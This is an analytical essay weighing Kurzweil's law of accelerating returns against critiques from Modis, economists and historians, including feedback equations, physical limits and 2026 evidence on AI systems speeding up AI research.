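In his 2012 reply to Modis, printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil wrote that the sixth paradigm was "indeed now underway" and pointed to stacked chips for memory and image sensors. But he called it "three-dimensional computing" and dropped the word "molecular". In his 2005 book, stacked silicon had been one of several steps on the way to the sixth paradigm.

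Kurzweil can fairly say that his broader forecast came first, since in 2001 he listed three-dimensional silicon chips among the candidates, along with optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. But he named so many candidates, without saying how much of the work the winner had to take over, that almost any progress would have counted as success. His more precise molecular forecast failed. Over the last twenty years, computing seems to have kept improving through a mixture of old and new methods, but more slowly than the premise requires.

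### Technologies that stopped

The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900, and the Boeing 787 flies at about the same speed today. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, a new airliner would now fly at around 27,000 kilometres an hour, nearly fast enough to orbit the Earth.

Concorde, a possible successor to subsonic airliners, carried passengers at more than twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that airlines bought very few. A better technology was not enough, because customers also had to want the improvement at its price.

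Kurzweil would answer that an airliner is not an information technology. He made this reply to Modis, who had cited American economic output, car accidents, AIDS deaths and nuclear power as examples of growth that slowed. The reply is fair for most of these, since car accidents have little to do with the price of computing. But Kurzweil had written in his 2005 book that the law applies "to all of technology, indeed to any evolutionary process", and had included a chart of American output rising exponentially. Limiting the law to information technologies makes it easier to defend, but also removes much of the reason to expect it to hold, which was a general theory of evolution.

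Some information technologies have slowed too, including clock speed, which Kurzweil had charted, and hard disks. He used the falling cost per bit of hard disks as evidence that the law extends beyond Moore's law, because different engineers at different companies had achieved it. That cost has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s, even though flash memory has replaced disks in most laptops. Flash took over because it is faster and sturdier, although it costs more per bit.

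### Modis's larger S-curve

Modis also objects that the small S-curves in the chain are parts of a larger S-curve, which levels off too. In his model, each step lasts longer than the one before until the larger curve reaches its midpoint, and then the steps get shorter. Someone loading boxes at a computer factory who noticed product names changing three times as often as before could conclude that the underlying technology was about 87 per cent exhausted.

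Kurzweil interprets the same observation as acceleration. Modis's figures can't show which reading is right, because steps 30 per cent as long as the longest one occur both at 13 per cent of the ceiling and at 87 per cent. Telling the two apart requires already knowing where the midpoint is. Modis expected the growth of Microsoft's Windows to end by the late 2020s. He placed its midpoint at Windows XP, which lasted five years before its successor appeared, but Windows 10 later lasted six.

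His other forecasts suffered from the fault he found in Kurzweil's, which was too much trust in a fitted curve:

- For Moore's law, he allowed at most an eightfold increase in transistors per processor from the level of 2012. Intel's Poulson processor, the newest on his chart, had 3.1 billion. Ten years later Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion, about 26 times as many, or 17 times as many per square millimetre.
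- American oil was his model case of an S-curve nearing completion. Production from shale then more than doubled the country's annual output between 2008 and 2024, taking it well past its 1970 peak.

The oil example supports Kurzweil because a new technique restarted growth in an industry that seemed to be running down. Modis's faith in S-curves therefore needs as much scrutiny as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials. Kurzweil's printed reply was less satisfying. He called the idea of a larger curve irrelevant because computing had already passed through several paradigms on a smooth exponential, but the early part of a larger S-curve would look the same.

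### Choosing the points after the fact

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis also complained that Kurzweil's book "lacks scientific rigor", particularly in checking data and estimating errors. Modis had himself collected the milestones on one of the book's central charts, from the Big Bang to the internet. He gathered 302 events from fifteen lists and grouped them into 28 milestones. By his own account, the lists were uneven. One came without dates, so he added them himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

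Modis assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under this rule, a shorter gap means a larger change. An exponential fit put the next five milestones at 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. An S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next two at 2033 and 2078. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that none of the five had appeared. Many people would now count generative AI as one. That would be a problem for both curves, because it came too early for the S-curve and the exponential predicted four others as well.

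Milestones may seem to crowd together towards the present only because people remember recent events in detail and few from the distant past. Modis raised this objection to his own work after someone told him he should have included Facebook. Kurzweil answered the charge that he chose events to suit his theory by using lists from many different authors, which guards against one person's preferences but not against a bias they all share. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) used ChatGPT to produce a newer set of 25 milestones and then edited the results, but a model trained on human writing probably has the same bias.

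The selection of machines on the computing chart matters less than Kurzweil's choice of technologies. He described the 49 machines as famous, and machines tend to become famous by being ahead of their time, but Nordhaus found exponential improvement after 1945 in a sample five times as large. The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of picking examples that fit and leaving out the many that don't. He answers that he uses basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per dollar, which carry over from one technique to the next. This rule is reasonable, but he would need to apply it to a full list of such measures drawn up in advance, including any that later stalled.

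### How far away are the physical limits?

Kurzweil accepts one final ceiling, set by physics. His estimate comes from Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calculated the most computing that one kilogram of matter could do:

maximum operations per second = 4 × energy / Planck's constant

If all of a laptop's mass became energy, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil notes that this would essentially be a thermonuclear explosion contained in a laptop. He considers 10⁴² operations per second more practical, and his curve has $1,000 buying that much around 2080. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach its limits this century, but in 2005 he wrote that it would do so, though only late in the century. At Epoch AI's current doubling time of 1.7 years, $1,000 would not buy 10⁴² operations per second until about 2180.

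Modis expects computing to stop at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the physical maximum because people will no longer want more, just as drivers stopped asking for faster cars. There is no sign of this yet in spending on AI chips. Still, the distance to a physical limit is weak evidence that engineers will keep approaching it. Airliners stopped getting faster at less than a millionth of the speed of light, for reasons unrelated to that limit.

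Heat could set a much nearer limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Nvidia's H100 uses roughly 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation. If an operation erases about a thousand bits, which is a rough guess, ordinary chips can become about 100,000 times more efficient, or 17 doublings, before they reach the limit. At one doubling every two years, that would happen in the 2050s.

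Kurzweil proposes to get around this with reversible computing, in which a machine keeps its intermediate results and then runs the calculation backwards, so that it erases almost nothing. Physicists have shown that this is possible in principle, and small test circuits exist. Correcting errors would still use energy, because it means erasing information. His claim that physics allows growth to continue for most of the century therefore depends on another successor technology, which so far exists only in the laboratory.

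## Does progress feed itself? The equations behind the law

Better tools help engineers build the next tools, but this feedback doesn't necessarily produce the accelerating curve Kurzweil describes. His equations give a double exponential only if new knowledge is added in exact proportion to existing knowledge and spending on computing also grows exponentially. The acceleration disappears if existing knowledge helps a little less, and the equations reach infinity at a finite date if it helps a little more. The most direct evidence of feedback now comes from companies that use AI to develop AI. An outside assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, while Google DeepMind measured no significant speed-up.

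### The model step by step

Kurzweil's model starts with two quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge is growing, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

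dW/dt = c₁c₂W

If c₁c₂ is 0.1, a stock of 100 units of knowledge grows by 10 units a year, and a stock of 200 grows by 20. Growth in proportion to size is exponential, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and V grows at the same rate. The doubling time is constant in this model, but Kurzweil wanted to explain why it seemed to be shrinking.

He therefore adds N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate c. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing power people buy, which is N × V:

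N = c₃e^(ct)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(ct) × W

Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge, which now rises exponentially. Adding up that rate over time gives the logarithm of W, and undoing the logarithm gives

W = W₀ exp(A e^(ct)), where A = c₁c₂c₃/c

Since exp(x) means eˣ, this is an exponential inside an exponential. Kurzweil gives this solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

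In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had printed a different solution to the same problem:

V = Cₐ × (C_b^(C_c × t))^(C_d × t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the exponent here contains t², and the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. Kurzweil mistakenly calls the formula a double exponential, which would have a growth rate that rises by the same percentage every year.

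The error didn't affect his dates, because he took them from the curve fitted to historical machines, which is a true double exponential. The printed formula would have changed his long-range forecasts. If it matched the fitted curve's value in 2000 and its doubling times in 1900 and 2000, it would give about 1/340 as much computing per dollar in 2050 and reach the fitted curve's 2050 level about seven years later.

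### Where the acceleration comes from

The doubling time in this model shrinks entirely because N, the spending on computing, grows. If spending were constant, the growth rate would be constant too. Kurzweil explains that cheaper computing attracts more spending, but the model has no equation for how buyers respond to lower prices. It assumes that spending grows exponentially, which produces the double exponential.

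This assumption also makes the model easy to test. The growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending, N, so whenever spending doubles, the doubling time should halve. The doubling time on Kurzweil's fitted curve halves every 57 years, so spending on computing should have grown by about 1.2 per cent a year and only doubled between the mid-1940s and 2005. By his own account, it went from a handful of projects to over a trillion dollars a year. Counting only research spending wouldn't reduce the mismatch much, since that also started from almost nothing.

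The model also overestimates recent progress. Spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, which in the model would cut a doubling time of 1.7 years to less than six weeks. No speedup close to that occurred, though this comparison is rougher because AI chips are only part of all computing and research takes time to produce results.

Kurzweil's appendix also derives a double exponential without N. He changes the growth equation to

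dW/dt = W + W ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm and the extra term represents a network effect. His reasoning is that if the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but doesn't double. He takes the value to each user as proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. If W starts at 1, the solution is exp(eᵗ − 1). Kurzweil's printed answer leaves out the −1, a harmless slip. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives the correct form.

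Kurzweil's derivation doesn't explain why knowledge of computer design should grow like the value of a network. He appears to have picked the term because it reproduces the trend he saw in the data, in which case it can't explain the trend.

### How much depends on one exponent

A more general version of the feedback equation shows how delicate the result is:

dW/dt = kWᵃ

The exponent a measures how strongly existing knowledge helps create more. At a = 1, twice as much knowledge produces new knowledge twice as fast, as in Kurzweil's basic model. At a = 0.5, it produces new knowledge only 1.41 times as fast, and at a = 1.5, 2.83 times as fast.

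Suppose W starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so growth begins at 10 per cent a year in all three cases. For a = 0.5, dividing both sides by √W and integrating over time gives W = (1 + t/20)². For a = 1, the solution is W = e^(t/10). For a = 1.5, it is W = 1/(1 − t/20)², whose denominator reaches zero in year 20.

| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
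| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 100 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

At a = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. Growth never stops, but it is polynomial, rising as a fixed power of time, so it eventually falls far behind any exponential. At a = 1.5, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. If a is slightly above 1, growth still reaches infinity in a finite time, but later. With the same starting growth rate, it takes 100 years at a = 1.1 and 1,000 years at a = 1.01.

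Two years before Kurzweil's essay, Moravec (1999) modelled the same question with the same letters, V and W, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people then add to knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law with no feedback. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore not evidence that better computers speed up the design of computers.

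If computers create the knowledge instead, the same assumption implies infinite computing power at a finite date. Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new ideas often make older ones obsolete. He tried much weaker versions and was surprised that they still led to infinity. The result stayed finite only when he reduced the relationship to V = W, which Kurzweil later used.

Kurzweil calls V = c₁W conservative because a better circuit and a better processor design usually multiply each other's benefits. It is conservative compared with V = e^W, but in his appendix he considers only exponents of 1 and above, which leaves out the possibility that each advance makes the next one harder. He rejects the infinite solutions because matter and energy are finite, and says the trends so far match a double exponential. These are reasonable grounds for preferring one curve to another, but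 they aren't evidence about how much old knowledge helps researchers find new knowledge.

### The analogy with biological evolution

Kurzweil expects feedback for a broader reason, which is that life evolved faster and faster. By his account, the first cells took billions of years to develop, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Early steps made later ones easier. For example, once body plans existed, organs such as the brain could evolve.

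In this account, "order" grows exponentially. Kurzweil defines order as how well information fits a purpose. In an essay reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of his book, he adds that a simpler solution can have more order than a complex one. The definition is sensible but has no unit, so nobody can check whether the order of living things has doubled.

His timeline also follows only the line of descent that leads to humans. Bacteria have been evolving for just as long, and a timeline for them would show little of this acceleration. Nearly all the major animal body plans appeared in or near the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, so by that measure evolution has slowed down. Our own line also produces new variants less often than it once did, since many bacteria can divide within an hour and a human generation takes more than twenty years.

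One experiment has measured the pace of evolution directly. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has been growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and freezing samples, so researchers can make descendants compete with their ancestors. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, with no sign of a ceiling. But the rise kept slowing, and about half of the gain came in the first 5,000 generations. That curve corresponds to an exponent far below 0.5.

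Kurzweil could reply that bacteria in a flask are refining an existing design, whereas the acceleration he describes comes from rare inventions such as DNA and brains. That is fair, but his equations describe smooth growth and don't model when rare inventions occur. Technology probably has stronger feedback than biology because engineers can plan ahead and copy ideas from unrelated fields. The premise could still be true without the analogy, but it would need evidence from technology itself.

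### What economists say about the exponent

Economists have argued about the same exponent since the 1990s. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer assumed that the output of new ideas is proportional to both the number of researchers and the existing stock of ideas, which makes a equal to 1. A constant number of researchers then produces exponential growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate, just as doubling N does in Kurzweil's model.

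Charles Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of researchers had risen severalfold since 1950 without making economies grow faster. He proposed a more flexible equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ, which plays the role of *a*, is higher if old ideas help people find new ones and lower if researchers find the easy ideas first. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Jones considered φ = 1 an arbitrary assumption and argued for a lower value, and later measurements of falling research productivity support him.

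Jones's model can still produce exponential growth with φ below 1, provided the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially. In the long run, ideas grow at a rate of

λ × (growth rate of researchers) / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, research effort that grows by 20 per cent a year yields technology that grows by 40 per cent a year, so the doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil's double exponential therefore needs both of his assumptions, because exponential growth in spending produces only an ordinary exponential if φ is below 1.

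This version fits the history of computing better than Kurzweil's own. It allows spending to grow much faster than 1.2 per cent a year without implying an absurdly short doubling time. It also implies that progress slows if spending levels off.

Human researchers come from a limited population, but if AI does the research, the number of researchers could grow with the available computing power. If L grows in proportion to A, their exponents, λ and φ, add up. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the total is 1.5, the value at which A reaches infinity in year 20 in the table. Moravec found the same effect when he let the number of computers grow along with the power of each one.

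Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the result means that progress would keep accelerating until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it. The result holds only if AI replaces people at every step of the research. Any steps that people still have to do limit the speed of the whole process.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much of its work AI does. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code going into its production systems, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). In a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was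 more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least collaborated, which means doing large portions of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

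OpenAI tracks how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed at real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

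### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Progress can't have sped up 45-fold just because engineers produce 45 times as much code. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the reason. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code takes half the time needed to develop a model. Making it 45 times faster would make the whole project 1.96 times faster, and making it instantaneous would make the project only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

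Choosing what to work on is one part of research that AI has been slower to take over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude performs well on clearly specified experiments, but that large gaps remain when it must use judgement to choose goals. Those gaps may be narrowing. In one internal test, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Its choices matched up to the human researchers' 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

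Experiments also need chips, no matter how quickly an agent can write the experiments' code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the whole industry was short of computing power. He thought the end state of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, was still "pretty far" away.

Staff estimates of their own productivity don't reliably solve these problems. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, but the company warned that this probably overstated the gain. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's surveys, based on METR's earlier research. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent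 longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save.

OpenAI took a better approach and asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in response to a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is a large gain but well below fourfold.

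### Has AI research sped up?

The strongest evidence that it has comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access. The blogger thezvi quotes its central estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. By thezvi's account, METR had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the change is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released.

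Outsiders can't fully check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report for its new model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human edits. An index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

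The two findings conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's index rose about 30 per cent faster after April, which matches the lower end of METR's range for Anthropic. The increase was not statistically significant, but a few months of data is probably too little to detect a real speed-up of that size. The companies also use different measures and may differ in how much their researchers rely on AI.

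Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models' capabilities. DeepMind had released more models since the October report, so the situation may have changed. But Kavukcuoglu was promoting those models, and the report's measurements are better evidence than a remark in an interview.

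A doubling in speed shows that feedback exists, but not how large the exponent is. Points on a capability index have no natural unit, and AI companies were increasing their spending at the same time. An exponent above 1 would mean that each improvement in AI keeps shortening the time to the next, even without extra spending, and one speed-up at one company isn't enough to establish that.

These measurements are also of AI models' abilities, whereas Kurzweil's V is computing power per dollar. AI may help engineers design better chips, but feedback through hardware has to wait for factories and data centres. Pichai said Google's computing power in 2026 depended on decisions he made in 2024, a delay that faster software research doesn't remove.

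## Inevitable, or made by people?

People can greatly change the pace of these trends, although one person or company seldom can. Hard disks improved several times faster after IBM changed course, and so did long-distance communications after American regulators changed course. Chips have improved at a steady pace since the 1970s, but only with about eighteen times as many researchers. Kurzweil is right in his fourth premise that the trends don't depend on particular inventors, but they do depend on how much people spend and how hard they compete.

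### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Kurzweil calls the smooth curves that emerge from so many separate projects "an inherent feature of evolutionary processes". But later in the same chapter he writes that competition between businesses is the main force behind the trends, and that stopping them would mean repealing capitalism. If the trends depend on competition, they might not hold under every economic system, as a law of evolution would.

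The word "inevitable" can stand for at least three claims:

- No particular person or company matters, because somebody else would soon have done the same work.
- No plausible change in spending or policy matters, because the trend would keep its pace anyway.
- Nature compels the trend, through physics or evolution, whatever people want.

Kurzweil compares technological progress to a gas, whose temperature doesn't depend on any one molecule. The comparison supports the claim that individual inventors are replaceable, but his predicted dates hold only if progress also doesn't depend on spending and policy. Anyone can raise a gas's temperature by heating it. Similarly, even if every inventor were replaceable, halving the research budget could still halve the rate of progress.

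There is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that inventions become inevitable once their components exist, citing how often several people make the same one independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in their *Introductory essay* on the social shaping of technology, reply that such inventions often differ in important ways. The integrated circuit fits both views. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild invented it within months of each other, but Kilby joined the parts with wires above the surface, while Noyce's version could be made as a solid block, which suited mass production much better.

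Losing a single chip company would matter far more today than in 1965, because chips have become harder to make and companies harder to replace. In the early 2000s about two dozen firms made the most advanced chips. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do, and all three buy their extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

### A forecast that became a plan

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil quoted a rival explanation from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". On this view, chip makers met the forecast because they had planned to meet it.

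Moore himself came to agree, and in 1996 he called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on The Technium by the former Wired editor Kevin Kelly, quotes both Moore and Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law. Mead said the law was about human belief and the effort people put into what they believe is possible.

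In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains how the prophecy could work. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and designs, which come from many organisations. Each has to start work years in advance, without knowing exactly what the others are doing. With a shared forecast, they all know what to aim for and when. In the 1990s the American chip industry's trade association turned the forecast into a detailed road map.

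Mody adds that even the heads of chip companies feel they have little choice, because they believe their competitors are committed to the same schedule. The pace can therefore feel like a fact of nature to everyone involved, even though their combined decisions produce it.

This explanation has limits too. Mollick (2006) calls Moore's law the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubts it was as accurate as people say. If transistor counts grew as irregularly as Tuomi found, the industry didn't simply follow a plan. Setting a target also doesn't ensure that a technology will work on time. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography expert Chris Mack recalls that the industry expected extreme ultraviolet machines as early as 2004, but the first phones with chips made on them didn't go on sale until 2019.

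### Did the same trends appear without a target?

Kurzweil accepts that the road map is a good example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but replies that the same exponential trends appear in technologies where nobody had set a target or even noticed that progress was speeding up. This is the right kind of evidence, and three of his examples can be used to test his claim.

The early history of computing partly supports Kurzweil. Moore drew his line through five points in 1965, but Nordhaus's data show that costs were already halving every year and a half in the decade after 1945, so belief in Moore's law can't have caused that earlier progress. However, rapid progress began during the Second World War, when governments paid for the first electronic computers. The war therefore had a large effect on the trend in Nordhaus's data, although Kurzweil sees no effect on his own chart, and there was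 almost no progress for the Great Depression to interrupt.

Governments kept paying after the war. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that military support mattered most while transistors were still worse than vacuum tubes by most commercial standards. Mack writes that the first integrated circuits cost much more than hand-wired ones, and that the only real customers were NASA and the American military. Moore recalled that only 10 to 20 per cent of the individual transistors made at the time worked. An ordinary business might have waited years before buying such a product.

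Hard disks, another of Kurzweil's examples, are weaker evidence of inevitability than they first appear. The Technium reports that IBM set the pace for disk density from 1956 to 1991, improving it by about 25 per cent a year, fast enough to protect its high profit margins. When smaller competitors began improving faster, IBM raised its target to 60 per cent. By the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year.

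| Growth in disk density per year | Doubling time in years | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| 60% | 1.5 | 110-fold |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024-fold |

DNA sequencing is Kurzweil's best example. When Rob Carlson first tried to publish his cost curves, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that costs were falling exponentially. Carlson told Kelly that most of the fall came from new methods, cheaper chemicals and running many reactions in parallel, with little help from Moore's law. So an exponential trend can begin without a shared expectation that it will happen. But the Human Genome Project was already paying for large amounts of sequencing, which gave companies a reason to build better machines.

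Kurzweil's reply therefore rebuts the claim that believing in a curve is enough to produce one. It doesn't show that spending is unimportant, because each of these trends had a large customer paying for it.

### A fixed course at a variable speed

Kelly defends a weaker form of inevitability. He thinks chips will improve exponentially in any civilisation that discovers microelectronics, because shrinking a circuit improves nearly everything about it at once. In 1967 Mead calculated that a chip's efficiency would rise with the cube of the reduction in size, so halving the dimensions would make it eight times as efficient. Most technologies, including car engines and electric motors, don't improve this way when they are made smaller. This is the strongest argument that nature shapes the trends, and it helps explain why aircraft never followed Moore's law.

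But Kelly grants that people set the speed. Moore told him that when chip makers realised a new generation of manufacturing technology was arriving every three years, they sped up to every two years to get ahead of one another. The pace changed even more in communications. According to Larry Roberts, who designed much of the internet's predecessor, the cost of sending data halved every 79 months from before 1960 until about 1993. After deregulation and new fibre-optic equipment, it halved every 12 months. Over ten years, the old rate cuts the cost by a factor of about three and the new one by about a thousand.

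Kelly concludes that we have little control over Moore's law "other than its doubling period". That exception matters a great deal for Kurzweil's argument, because the dates he predicts depend on the doubling time.

One of Kelly's arguments also looks weak now. In 2009 he asked why solar panels and batteries weren't improving exponentially if belief and investment were enough to make that happen. But solar panels had been getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate since the 1970s. Between 2010 and 2020 the prices of solar modules and lithium-ion battery packs each fell by about 90 per cent, halving about every three years. German subsidies for solar power and Chinese investment in factories had created a much larger market. The improvement had to be physically possible, but public policy had a lot to do with when it happened.

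He also guesses that if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, chips would still have improved exponentially, only more slowly. MacKenzie and Wajcman's account of Soviet industry suggests they might have improved much more slowly. The state rewarded factory managers for the quantity they produced each quarter, so they had little reason to risk stopping production to install new equipment. Reforms in 1965 tied rewards to profit, but officials still set the prices, so the most profitable products were old ones whose costs had fallen, and innovation slowed further.

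The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to the idea of technology as destiny. He argues that technology doesn't create itself, and that people who talk as if it did stop giving credit, and eventually money and power, to those who do the work. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that people who think technology simply happens ask only how to adapt to it, which takes decisions about technology out of politics. Both objections are to the effects of believing that technology is inevitable, and a belief can have bad effects and still be true. They matter here because the belief may affect the outcome, as it seems to have done for chip makers.

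### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures how much research was needed to sustain the growth in chip density. They added up the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers, then divided it by the wage of a skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could pay for. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed to achieve this rose by a factor of more than 18, so each researcher's contribution halved about once a decade.

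Density doubled nearly 22 times over the 43 years, so those figures imply that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken roughly 14 per cent longer than the last.

| | Actual growth in researchers | Researchers fixed at the 1971 level |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings, 1971–2014 | nearly 22 | about 10 |
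| Gain in density | more than 3 million-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Doubling time in 2014 | 2 years | about 8 years |

The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, extra people add less, and a fixed workforce would have made more progress than calculated. Some of the money also went on goals other than density, such as lower power use. But even a much smaller effect would contradict the claim that spending doesn't matter.

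The same figures correspond to an exponent of about 0.8 in the feedback equation, below the value of 1 that Kurzweil's model assumes. Better chips still help engineers design the next ones, but they haven't helped enough to keep the doubling time constant without more people.

Kurzweil could answer that the extra researchers are part of his law, since he expects successful technologies to attract more resources. That fairly describes what happened, but it means the trend depends on the market growing quickly enough to pay for the researchers, at least until AI can replace them.

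### Does cost fall with time or with production?

Moore's law relates progress to the calendar. An older rule relates it to experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call such a relationship an experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost = c × X^(−w)

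X is the total produced so far, c is a constant, and w measures how quickly cost falls with experience. If the total doubles every D years, the cost halves every D/w years. The experience curve then produces an exponential trend over time, so a chart of cost against date looks the same under both rules.

Kurzweil writes that the number of bits of computer memory shipped doubled every 1.1 years, while the cost per bit halved every 1.5 years. That implies a w of 0.73, or a 40 per cent fall in cost with each doubling of production. Both rules fit the past figures, but their predictions differ greatly if production slows.

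| Production doubles every | Cost halves every, if experience drives it | Cost halves every, if time drives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared the two rules in 2013 using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates, then checked them against what followed. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the two rules made nearly the same forecasts.

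Ordinary market data also leave open which change causes which. More production may make a product cheaper, but a cheaper product also sells more.

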